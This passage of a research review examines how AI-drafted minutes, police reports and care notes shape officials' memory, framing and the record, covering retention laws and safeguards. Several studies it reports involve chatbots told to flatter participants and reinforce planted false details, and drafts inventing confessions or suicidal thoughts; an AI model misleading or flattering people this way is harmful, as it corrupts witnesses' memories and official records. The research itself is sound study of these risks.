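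Officials also attend many similar events, and a clerk can easily attribute a remark from the March meeting to the April one. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same pattern but differed in important details. The participants then heard an account containing misinformation. When the researchers warned them afterwards, they accepted less of it in a recognition test, where people judge items shown to them. So a late warning can help people reject false details, even about events that are easy to mix up.

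### Witnesses who write with a chatbot

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, a very small study, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 participants a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery in a shop. The video is hard to follow. Someone in a helmet enters, people collapse, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls across the floor, but no weapon is clearly visible. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot, and the other 15 used a version that followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, which uses open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoids leading ones, such as whether it was red.

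An hour later, both groups averaged 24.2 on 50 factual questions. But the people who had used the ordinary chatbot judged the intruder more harshly. On a scale from 3 (harshest) to 21 (most favourable), they averaged 8.2 and the others 10.0.

The difference looks like an effect of framing, since both groups remembered the same number of facts but drew different conclusions about the man. The evidence is weak, though, because the groups were tiny, the researchers compared them on several measures, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. No group wrote without AI, so the study can't show whether either chatbot improved or worsened people's memories.

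Some participants submitted a statement written entirely by the chatbot, while others wrote their own and asked only for help with structure or language. One participant said the interviewing version had asked about things like the shelves and people's clothes, which a witness might not think to mention. Such questions can help a witness who remembers these details, but they may also prompt a guess.

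### Chatbots that mislead on purpose

The best-known earlier experiment on AI and witnesses is by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. These participants answered in a survey, in a chat with a scripted bot, or in a chat with a language model that the researchers had told to agree with them and reinforce their answers.

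The table shows how many of the five false details people on average went on to report as true, as a percentage.

| After the video | Straight away | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language model had the largest effect, which was still present after a week. But the group that answered no questions made nearly twice as many mistakes after a week as at first, so the gap between it and the language-model group shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. Memory gets worse over time even without software. A clerk can reread accurate minutes a week after a meeting, but the participants in the experiment had no such record.

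The study is mainly of historical interest for drafting. Its model was given planted falsehoods and instructed to flatter. When a participant agreed that there was a car, the model congratulated them and added details. Software that writes minutes has no such instructions, and it produces a text rather than a conversation.

Some of the same researchers later compared texts with conversations in an experiment that Hedrih (2026) described in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. They asked 180 people to read an article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short break, some read an AI-written summary of the article, some discussed it with a chatbot, and some did neither. The summaries and chatbots were honest for half of the people who used them and misleading for the other half.

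People who talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. Those who read the misleading summary reported slightly more than people who read or heard nothing misleading, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the summary.

Spearing and colleagues, by contrast, found that just reading a faulty report impaired memory. They had far more participants and waited 24 hours before showing the report, whereas the summary came soon after the article. The longer delay may have given people time to forget, which would fit Stille and colleagues' account of timing. If that is the reason, an official should read the draft on the day of the event.

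Editing a draft falls somewhere between reading a summary and having a conversation, because the official has to decide what to do with each sentence and sometimes writes one in response. None of these experiments had people edit a text about something they had witnessed and then tested their memory of it, so it isn't clear which result better predicts what an editor will remember.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

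An official can remember every point in a report correctly and still forget where the points came from. Psychologists use the term "source memory" for the ability to remember where an idea or sentence came from.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory after people had worked with a chatbot. In the first session, 184 adults in the US and UK received eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas for each in a few keywords. They had to think of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copy them from the chatbot for the other half. They then turned every idea into a sentence, alternating between their own words and the chatbot's, which produced all four combinations of human and AI ideas and wording.

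About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the wording had been their own or had come with AI support, and how sure they were.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 |
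| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people were right only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who had done everything themselves were right 92.4% of the time. The researchers compare these results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds were about 12 for people who had done everything themselves and 0.6 for those who had put an AI idea in their own words, a 95% reduction.

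People's confidence fell by only about five points out of 100, while their accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points. In these mixed cases, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated by about 12% how many ideas they had attributed correctly.

This is partly because participants saw the sentences again but not the original keywords. They were much better at remembering who had written the sentences than where the ideas came from, with 79% to 92% correct on writing in all four combinations. When someone recognises a sentence as their own, it is natural to assume the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people who had forgotten an idea's source tended to guess that it was their own, while those who had forgotten who wrote a sentence tended to guess AI.

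Careful rewording may improve a draft but make it harder for the editor to remember which points came from the software. An official who leaves a sentence untouched may later remember that the software wrote it, but one who keeps the point and rewords the sentence, as many writers in Bhat and colleagues' study did, is closer to the worst case in the table.

The study doesn't show how often this would happen to officials. Fewer than one in ten participants guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work, so most had no reason to keep track, whereas a police officer knows that a court may ask. The participants were also inventing solutions, so they had only the memory of thinking of them, while an officer who saw a driver's hands shake also remembers the sight. Psychologists think that people use such remembered sights and sounds to work out where a memory came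 from.

The difficulty is greatest for statements that have no image attached. Suppose Officer Smith, from Axon's sample report, testifies eight months after the traffic stop. A lawyer asks whether the driver really "acknowledged the infraction" or whether the software wrote that phrase. Smith remembers the stop and editing the report, and sincerely believes that the driver admitted it. Smith may be right, but that confidence is a poor guide, and because Draft One does not keep the original draft, nobody can check whether the phrase was there before Smith began to edit.

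The ACLU goes further and calls the contamination of officers' memory "not even theoretically solvable". That seems too strong for wrong details, given how well active review and footage worked in the study by Spearing and colleagues. The claim is more convincing for source memory, because once a person has merged their own recollection with someone else's sentence, no later effort will reliably separate them, and only a record from the time can show which was which.

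Research is mixed on whether recalling an event before reading the draft protects an editor's memory of it. In some studies, people who recalled an event first were better at resisting misinformation. In others they were worse, mainly when the first test asked about the same details as the final test. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* reports that the result can also depend on how long people wait before the final test. Writing an account first would still leave a record of what the official remembered at the time, whatever it did to their memory.

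### What the committee remembers

The library committee's seven members will talk about the meeting afterwards. Conversation makes people's memories more alike even when nobody writes anything down.

Momennejad, Duker and Coman (2019), in *Bridge ties bind collective memories*, measured this with 192 people in groups of 16. Everyone read a story that contained 30 key items and wrote down what they remembered. They then had four typed conversations of two and a half minutes, each with a different partner, to try to remember the story together. Finally, working alone, they again wrote down what they remembered.

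The researchers scored each pair of people by dividing the number of items both remembered by the number at least one of them remembered. If two councillors each remember four points from the library meeting and have two in common, they remember six different points between them and score 2 / 6, or about 0.33. A score of 1 would mean they remembered exactly the same things.

After ten minutes of conversation, the average score had risen by about 0.2. It rose by 0.22 in groups where people first talked to someone outside their cluster of four, and by 0.18 where they first talked within it. That difference was borderline, and the experiment had only 12 groups. A plausible explanation is that an early conversation with an outsider brings in details that spread through the cluster before its members settle on a version.

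Minutes that reach all seven members on the evening of the meeting could have a stronger effect than any of these conversations, because every member would read the same version before talking to anyone else. *Memory's Malleability* (Brown, Kouri and Hirst, 2012) reports that the person who talks most in a conversation has the greatest influence on what the group later remembers, and seems to matter more than a person the group regards as an expert. *On the Formation of Collective Memories* (Cuc, Ozuru and colleagues, 2006) tested the role of such a "dominant narrator" by having people recall stories alone, then together, then alone again. It concluded that conversation does not always produce a shared memory, and that the presence of a narrator is one condition that favours it. Minutes are a kind of narrator that nobody can interrupt, but many people barely read them.

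Retelling also affects what people forget. *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* describes the basic experiment, in which two people learn the same lists of words grouped by category, and then one practises recalling some of the words while the other listens. If the speaker recalls "apple" and "pear", both people later find it harder to remember "plum", which nobody mentioned. According to *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, the same thing happens when people talk about their memories of the September 11 attacks.

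A library committee member who reads "concerns about transport" in the minute may think of buses and parking, and find it harder to recall the actual complaint, that nobody had asked the older users. If so, that detail would be missing from the members' memories as well as the minute, and nobody would ask for a correction.

This forgetting seems to occur when listeners recall the event along with the speaker, so it may not affect someone who only skims the draft. The clerk, who reads each line and asks whether it happened, could be more affected than the members. Careful review would then protect the clerk's memory against false details, as it did for Spearing and colleagues' participants, but weaken their memory of true details that the draft leaves out.

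That is a guess, because none of these experiments used real minutes, or serving officers editing a report on an incident they had attended. They also didn't compare AI drafts with human ones, and a clerk's minutes may shape a committee's memory just as much as an AI's would. Any council could start by asking members to write down the three points they remember best, once before the minutes go out and again a month later.

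## What the record keeps and who relies on it later

A month after the library meeting, the committee meets again to hear about transport and take its final vote. It first approves the minutes of the last meeting, which usually takes a few seconds. Most members now remember that discussion only roughly. If the minute reads "agreed to proceed", anyone who speaks against the move will seem to be reopening a decision, whereas if it reads "deferred", the same speech is an ordinary part of reaching a decision.

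Company boards follow much the same routine. In *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance advises directors to approve the minutes as the official record at their next meeting, and says companies should then delete the AI-generated material used to prepare them. UK law requires companies to keep board minutes for ten years. Keeping a single approved text prevents arguments about which version counts, but a director who doubts a sentence years later will have little to check it against except other people's memories.

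### Readers who were not there

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge someone, and with what. A judge may rely on it when deciding whether the police had good grounds for an arrest and whether to hold the person before trial. Defence lawyers read it when they consider challenging a search or advise a client on a plea offer. It can come up again at sentencing.

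Suppose an officer's report on a quarrel between neighbours says a man "became aggressive", where a witness would have said he "raised his voice". The prosecutor may add a charge because of the phrase, the judge may set stricter bail conditions because of the charge, and the man may plead guilty to get the case over with. If he does, no lawyer will question the officer about the phrase at trial. The body camera footage could show how he behaved, but someone would first have to think two such ordinary words worth checking. That seems least likely with minor offences, which police investigate little further, so the case rests mostly on the report.

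Care records can reach people even further from the event. A panel allocating care hours, hospital staff planning a discharge and next year's social worker may all read the note about Mrs Smith without having seen her on the stairs. They also use it to decide what to ask. A nurse who reads "copes at home" may skip the question about stairs, and then nothing new in the file contradicts the note.

Karl Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that public bodies exercise power through the records they create as well as the decisions they announce, because a case summary or chronology determines what the next person sees as relevant or settled. Most rules on public-sector AI focus on whether software influenced a decision. In Hopkins's view, officials may have done much of the real work by the time anyone asks that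 question.

All these readers would treat a tired clerk's text the same way. But if they doubt a phrase in an AI-drafted record, they may also want to know whether the official chose it or only left it in.

### What Draft One leaves behind

EFF used public records requests and Axon's own manuals to try to find out whether anyone could answer that question for police reports. It found that Draft One discards both the first draft and the edited versions as soon as the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager told a roundtable that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. US prosecutors have to share certain evidence with the defence, so defence lawyers could ask for a saved draft.

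Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer who types a report to save every version. EFF answers that a Draft One report, unlike a typed report, is written by both Axon's software and the officer, and so amounts to two records.

Axon's comparison has some force, because police have never had to keep the sentences they delete. But in the Harris County study, researchers needed the prosecutors' drafts, which were in the court files, to count how many of the proposed findings the judges had adopted word for word. If those drafts had disappeared when the judges signed, the findings would have looked like the judges' own work.

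Deleting the draft can also hurt careful officers. An officer who struck out a confession the software had invented has no proof of the correction, and a department has no proof that its officers review drafts properly. EFF also warns that an officer who lies in a report could blame the software.

The Draft One logs that EFF examined show when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but contain nothing about the text. Each log covers one report or one officer, so a police chief who wants to know how often the department uses the software may have to go through hundreds.

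Departments that print a disclosure in every AI-assisted report can search for it. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025 this way. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not make such a list, but Axon apparently could. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their Draft One reports for a journalist, a company representative exported the data and wrote that Axon tracked the reports internally.

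Even a complete list would not show whether "became aggressive" came from the software or the officer. The free ChatGPT account that Kingsland's city manager used was more informative because it still held the prompts and drafts.

### Disclosure laws

California has passed a law that deals directly with the missing draft. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, according to the legislature's analysis of *SB 524*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025. It is now *Penal Code section 13663*, and police forces in the state must have a policy that puts it into effect.

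Every report that an officer writes wholly or partly with AI must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft, the text that AI produced on its own, for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which footage went into it. The software supplier may not sell the police's information, but may look at it to fix faults, reduce bias or improve accuracy.

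Draft One, as EFF described it in 2025, could not meet these rules, so a California department that wants to use it needs a version that saves the first draft. With that draft, a defence lawyer could compare "raised his voice" with "became aggressive" and ask the officer about the change.

The comparison would not always be reliable. The bill the California Legislature (2025) first considered would have required the program to keep every change to the draft and record who made it, but the final law requires neither. If a sergeant edits the report after the officer, the two texts will show what changed but not who changed it.

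A second draft from the software could mislead the lawyer further. Suppose the first draft reads "raised his voice", and the officer asks for another, which reads "became aggressive", and signs it. The law requires the agency to keep only the first draft, so it will look as if the officer made the wording harsher when the software did.

The law covers only software that drafts from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into a general chatbot may fall outside it. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. That seems fair, because the officer didn't write it, but it may stop a lawyer from treating a difference between the draft and the final report as the officer contradicting an earlier account.

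Since the signature covers only facts, the kept draft is more useful for finding out where a framing came from.

The Associated Press reported in *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* that California was the first state to require officers to disclose their use of generative AI, but EFF had already named Utah among the states passing laws on the subject. EFF's investigation described Utah's law as requiring disclosure that AI had generated a police report, and mentioned no requirement to keep the draft.

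Disclosure makes it possible to count reports drafted with AI, as Palm Beach showed, and it lets a defence lawyer know that there was once a draft to ask about. It helps much less in judging a particular sentence, because the notice is the same whether the officer rewrote the whole report or changed nothing. In one of the misinformation experiments, general warnings about AI also did little to counter a misleading article, so a judge who reads the notice may form much the same impression of the man who "became aggressive" as one who does not.

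### What archives tell officials to keep

Most AI-drafted records aren't police reports, and general rules about public records determine what happens to them. In August 2026 William Fischer, the US government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). The National Archives of Australia updated its advice, *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, a month later. The state of New South Wales addresses similar topics in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping*.

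| Body | What officials should keep | What they may destroy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NARA | AI meeting summaries that staff circulate or that serve as the official record | Rough notes and early drafts that nobody else saw, and working records once the later record exists |
| National Archives of Australia | AI drafts that contribute substantially to a significant record or support a decision, with the prompts where they help explain it | Minor drafts, and draft transcripts of routine meetings after staff accept and file the minutes |
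| NSW Government | A note that AI generated the record, the software and the prompts, plus any drafts that show how officials reached a decision | Other drafts, under normal practice |

Under NARA's test, whether material is a federal record depends on what officials did with it. If a clerk alone corrects an AI draft of the library minutes, the draft is probably not a record. If the clerk emails it to the chair for comments, it probably becomes an "intermediary" record, which the clerk may destroy as soon as the final minutes exist. Either way, the draft can be gone within a day, although NARA leaves each agency to judge its own material.

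NARA also tells agencies that the use of AI is "secondary" when they decide how long to keep a document. This makes sense for filing, because an office needs a bridge inspection report for as long as the bridge stands, whether a person or an AI drafted it. But anyone asking who framed the report needs to know whether AI was used, as one of the first things.

The National Archives of Australia asks how much the AI text contributed, which has an odd consequence for routine documents. Staff may generally destroy AI text that they edited before using it, but they may decide to keep a good draft that needed little work, because it formed a substantial basis for the final document.

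This makes sense to an archivist, but it would leave a very skewed sample for anyone who later wanted to study editing. Suppose an office produces 100 AI drafts, and staff rewrite 70 and barely touch 30. If the office keeps only those 30, a researcher who compares them with the final documents will conclude that staff changed almost nothing. The 70 rewritten drafts, which would have shown what people corrected, will be gone. This shouldn't happen with high-risk or significant records, because the archive wants their main drafts kept.

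The same archive expects officials to accept more AI text as final, with little or no review, as the quality of that text improves. It wants agencies to label such records as AI-generated and "unconfirmed". This label would be more useful to a future reader than a general disclosure, because it shows whether anyone checked the text.

The New Zealand Government comes closest to keeping the correction itself, advising that agencies may need to retain the AI summary of a meeting, the manual edits that staff accepted and a note of which tool they used. In *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026), the State Records Office of Western Australia asks agencies to appoint an officer accountable for AI and to document each technology, its purpose and the records they expect it to produce. A resident could learn from such a register that the council uses AI for minutes, but not what the software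 wrote about the library.

In a written answer headed *Public Sector*, the UK technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) told an MP that the existing code of practice on public records covers government use of language models. She said that whether departments keep the information, and for how long, depends on the technology.

According to the Incubator for AI's *Privacy notice* (2026) for Minute, each organisation using the tool chooses a retention period, and Minute automatically deletes recordings, transcripts and minutes when that period ends. Officials therefore have to save the approved minutes elsewhere. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) requires staff to check every transcript and makes the meeting organiser responsible for keeping or deleting it. NHS England advises that a recording made for the minute-taker can be deleted as soon as the minutes exist.

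These periods can end just when someone needs the material. In *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days*, the University of Manchester explains that meeting organisers can extend the limit. If the library committee's council had the same 30-day limit and nobody changed it, the transcript would expire at about the time the members met to approve the minutes. A member who objected that "agreed to proceed" was too strong might find that the transcript had already expired.

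### Reasons to delete

Keeping drafts can harm the people described in them. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute about drafts that contained false reports of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a draft about Mrs Smith contains such a report and her social worker removes it. If the council keeps the draft in her file, a locum who searches the file for risks in a hurry could find the false report and miss the correction.

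The National Archives of Australia also warns agencies that keeping too much makes storage and management more expensive and the authoritative version harder to find, leaves sensitive information at risk for longer, and slows freedom of information requests. The archive therefore wants systems to delete low-value AI material automatically, but to stop when the material is needed for a court case, an inquiry or an information request.

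Saved drafts can also become public. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, confirms in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers text that public servants generate with AI for work, along with their prompts. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority has to search it. An authority can't withhold a draft just because it is inaccurate, though it should explain its doubts to the requester. In *AI Governance Card*, Maryland's Department of Information Technology tells state agencies to decide whether to record each meeting instead of recording by default, partly because the public may be able to obtain the notes.

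People may also speak differently if they know that software is transcribing them. A legal blog, Lexgo's *On the record*, warns employers that transcription can affect how people behave in sensitive meetings, lead to unhelpful disclosures in court and endanger the confidentiality of legal advice. A councillor who has doubts about the library's running costs might raise them with colleagues but not while software is recording every aside, which would make the discussion less useful even if the transcript were accurate.

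Most of these objections apply much more to recordings and transcripts than to first drafts. At 150 words a minute, two hours of talk comes to about 18,000 words, while the draft minutes might run to 600, with hardly any asides. A council could delete the transcript and keep the draft, which would take up little storage and do little to discourage frank discussion. Later readers could then see what the clerk changed.

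Without the recording, later readers could not tell whether the software or the clerk was right. If the clerk had changed "deferred" to "agreed to proceed", a resident who obtained both versions might suspect that the council was hiding the objections. The clerk might only have been correcting the software's false statement that the project had stopped, but would struggle to prove it.

The privacy argument is harder to answer for case files, because even a one-page draft can contain a damaging falsehood. The council would at least have to keep drafts separate from the file that staff use every day and limit who can open them.

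### Looking for AI's traces in public documents

If nobody kept the draft, researchers can still look for signs of AI in the finished text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) looked for them in 3,068 public documents from ten US and Chinese sources, including ministries, a military newspaper and the US government's official journal. It compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with documents from 2021, before ChatGPT. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified each document section by section and estimated the share of its text that was AI-generated.

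The shares were close to zero for every source in 2021. By 2026 they averaged 5% across the US sources and 7% across the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, had the highest share at 13%. *Military Review*, an army journal, had the highest share among the US sources at 10%. The detector found no sign of AI in releases from the White House science office or in AI-related notices in the Federal Register.

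An average of 5% could mean that software wrote one entire document in twenty, or one paragraph in twenty of every document. Only the second looks much like officials using AI for occasional passages. Some samples were also small. The White House science office contributed just five documents for 2026, so its clean result means little.

Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that people can evade detectors deliberately or by paraphrasing, that detectors may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram handles Chinese. Pangram's maker also helped to fund the study. The researchers recommend using detector scores to follow broad trends and choose where to investigate, not to accuse the writers of particular documents.

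Even a perfect detector of AI wording would miss much of what matters about first drafts. A clerk who completely rewords an AI-drafted minute but keeps its framing may leave no trace of the software, while an official who writes a document alone and then has a chatbot tidy the grammar could set off the detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan list the ability to distinguish AI drafting from AI editing among the improvements that detection still needs.

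### When one summary feeds the next

Institutions also use old records to write new ones. Before an annual review, a social worker might ask software to summarise Mrs Smith's file, including notes that began as AI drafts.

Suppose the first note on Mrs Smith reads "copes at home but finds the stairs difficult". The summary for the review shortens this to "copes at home". A year later, someone asks the software for a chronology of the case, and it uses both documents to write that she "has consistently coped at home". To a manager who opens the file, the three documents look like three observations that agree, but they all come from one visit, when the social worker noticed the trouble with the stairs.

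A detail can be lost within a few summaries. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the remark about the stairs, and each is based only on the one before, the remark has about a 51% chance of surviving three summaries (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Review helps most at the first step, because the social worker who was there can put the remark back. If she always does, the chance rises to 64%. Later reviewers who never met Mrs Smith can check a summary only against the file. If they compare it with the previous summary rather than the original note, they won't notice a remark that was already missing.

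Officials lost details in this way long before language models, whenever one summarised another's summary. But a nurse, a manager and a social worker will probably leave out different things, while a single model may skew its summaries in the same direction each time. If it tends to describe women's difficulties more mildly, as the Gemma model did in Rickman's test, each new summary could make Mrs Smith sound a little more capable.

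The evidence for such a build-up is indirect. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that small shifts grew in simulations of a social network, where everybody keeps writing, but only three or four people may read a case file in turn. Rickman compared summaries after a single round. Neither result shows how far a slant would grow in a real file, where someone may visit Mrs Smith between summaries and write down what they see.

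Rickman's method would extend easily to this question. Researchers could have a model summarise its own summaries of the paired care notes and see whether the gap between men and women widens. This would be harder with real files, because researchers would need every version in the chain. A council would normally still have the signed note in which "copes" first appeared, but probably not the draft. A researcher could therefore trace the word back to the visit, but not find out whether it came from the social worker or the software.

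## Which safeguards protect independent judgment

Suppose the clerk of the library committee writes two sentences before opening the software's draft: "No final decision yet. Two members asked why nobody had spoken to the older users." The draft reads "agreed to proceed, subject to concerns about transport". Comparing the two, the clerk can see that the draft overstates the agreement and omits the question about older users. Without the note, the clerk would have to spot both problems from memory while reading the draft.

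This suggests that people who trust review and people who think the draft determines how reviewers see events are each partly right. A draft may do a good deal of harm to an official's judgment, but little if the official has already written down their own account. Editors notice a draft's framing by comparing it with another accurate account they have in mind, and notes written beforehand give them a record of that account.

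Experiments outside government support the idea that order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either customer reviews or Amazon's AI summary of reviews, and a third time after reading the other. Both the reviews and the summaries came in positive and negative versions. The AI summary changed opinions more when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

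*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a similar result for numerical estimates. On average, people who saw an anchor before the background information ended up about halfway from the anchor to the right answer, while those who saw it afterwards got about two-thirds of the way.

An official who attended a meeting heard the discussion before reading the AI summary, which offers some reassurance to those who trust review as a safeguard. But the official has not yet turned two hours of remarks into an account of their own. A locum who opens a case file at the summary reads it before the source, and could read the original notes first instead.

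Procedures take up officials' time, so quicker measures such as warnings are attractive. The table lists the main safeguards and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Safeguard | Intended effect | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Make the editor suspicious | Experiments with people editing AI text |
| Less slanted drafts | Remove some of the slant before anyone edits | Experiment with people editing AI text |
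| Training | Teach officials when to rely on the software | Trials with judges and doctors |
| Own note first | Give the editor a separate account | Experiments on essays and diagnoses |
| Question about the draft's assumptions | Point the editor to a particular choice | Experiment on AI-assisted writing |
| Deliberate gaps | Make the official write the key words | Police software has gaps for missing facts; related tests on problem-solving |
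| Two contrasting drafts | Show that another accurate account exists | A proposal, with support from research on anchoring |
| Links to the recording | Make each sentence quick to check | Trial of a court tool that quotes its sources |
| Second reviewer who has not seen the draft | Add another person's account | A proposal, with indirect evidence from public consultations |

### Warnings and less slanted drafts

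Warnings did little in the co-writing experiments. Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers for a follow-up that tested warnings on people editing a complete AI paragraph. Some saw a pop-up about a change that earlier writers had disliked (for example, "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"). Others saw one about a change that earlier writers had welcomed, such as clearer writing, and the rest saw both kinds or neither.

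Writers who saw no warning edited the AI paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept the AI's text.

The result is also discouraging because research on anchoring had suggested that effort helps people who know which way to adjust, and writers who are warned that AI makes opinions sound more extreme know this. But the writers still had to find the exaggerated wording, and they had little at stake. A clerk who knows that the software tends to make decisions sound firmer would face the same task but have more at stake, because seven committee members might complain.

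If editors won't remove the slant, developers could try to prevent it. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They first added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

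A more elaborate method cut the shift to 3.4 points, a reduction of about 55%. The AI model wrote several versions of each paragraph, and software trained on readers' ratings from the main study predicted how extreme each would sound. Another trained model used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would sound. The system chose the AI version whose score was closest to that prediction.

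With the change, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without it. The change also removed about a quarter of the gain in apparent confidence and clarity, which writers had enjoyed. Readers who saw a writer as extreme tended to see them as confident too, so the researchers could not easily reduce one impression without reducing the other.

A council is better placed than an individual writer to adopt less slanted software, because it can choose it even if staff prefer a smoother product. Minutes also don't have to make anyone sound confident. This safeguard takes none of the official's time and doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. The difficulty is the training data. Röttger and colleagues had ratings of 10,008 paragraphs, many written without AI, while a developer of minutes software would need minutes written without AI to show what the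 draft should sound like.

### Training

Training seems to have affected when judges used JudgeGPT, a chatbot that can search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built it with Pakistan's judiciary and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The largest received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course.

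The course on JudgeGPT had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges to check the chatbot's sources and warned them against open-ended legal questions, which can lead it to invent answers. After 40 weeks, these judges had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges who took the general course.

The researchers had an AI model sort the conversations by the role the judge gave the chatbot. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the matter and wanted the chatbot to write up or edit the decision. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, for example asking whether an accused person was entitled to bail in a smuggling case. Mehmood and colleagues report that the course on JudgeGPT encouraged judges to decide first and have the chatbot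 carry out the decision, and that it moved them towards using the chatbot to improve and summarise text.

A judge who types "Bail refused because he has twice failed to appear; put this into an order" has already chosen the reason that will lead the order. If the judge instead pastes in the facts and asks for an order, the software chooses that reason, and the judge edits a draft already framed around it.

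Deciding first doesn't seem to have slowed the courts. Districts with a typical share of judges from the first round of training resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and the rate of appeals didn't rise. In blind comparisons of judgments by the same judge before and after the course, an AI model preferred the later one about 59% of the time, compared with 42% in the group without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

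The logs are weaker evidence that the decisions were the judges' own. A judge who asked the chatbot to write up a refusal of bail may have decided to refuse after reading its answer to an earlier question. Appeals are also a poor test of framing, since a litigant can accept an outcome without noticing that the order emphasises the wrong reason.

Doctors who had longer training still followed bad advice. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

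*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given correct AI suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while doctors given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The faulty suggestions were in three of the six cases, so if they did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

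Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, but a large effect remained even after 20 hours of instruction. The judges' course may have worked better because it taught them a different way of working as well as advising them to be careful. This explanation is only plausible, because the two trials measured such different things.

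### Writing an account first

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people think before they see a machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that these measures reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People often found the most effective measures the most frustrating.

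Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, notes that asking people to commit to a judgment first is among the measures that work fairly reliably for single decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent, and three forcing measures failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

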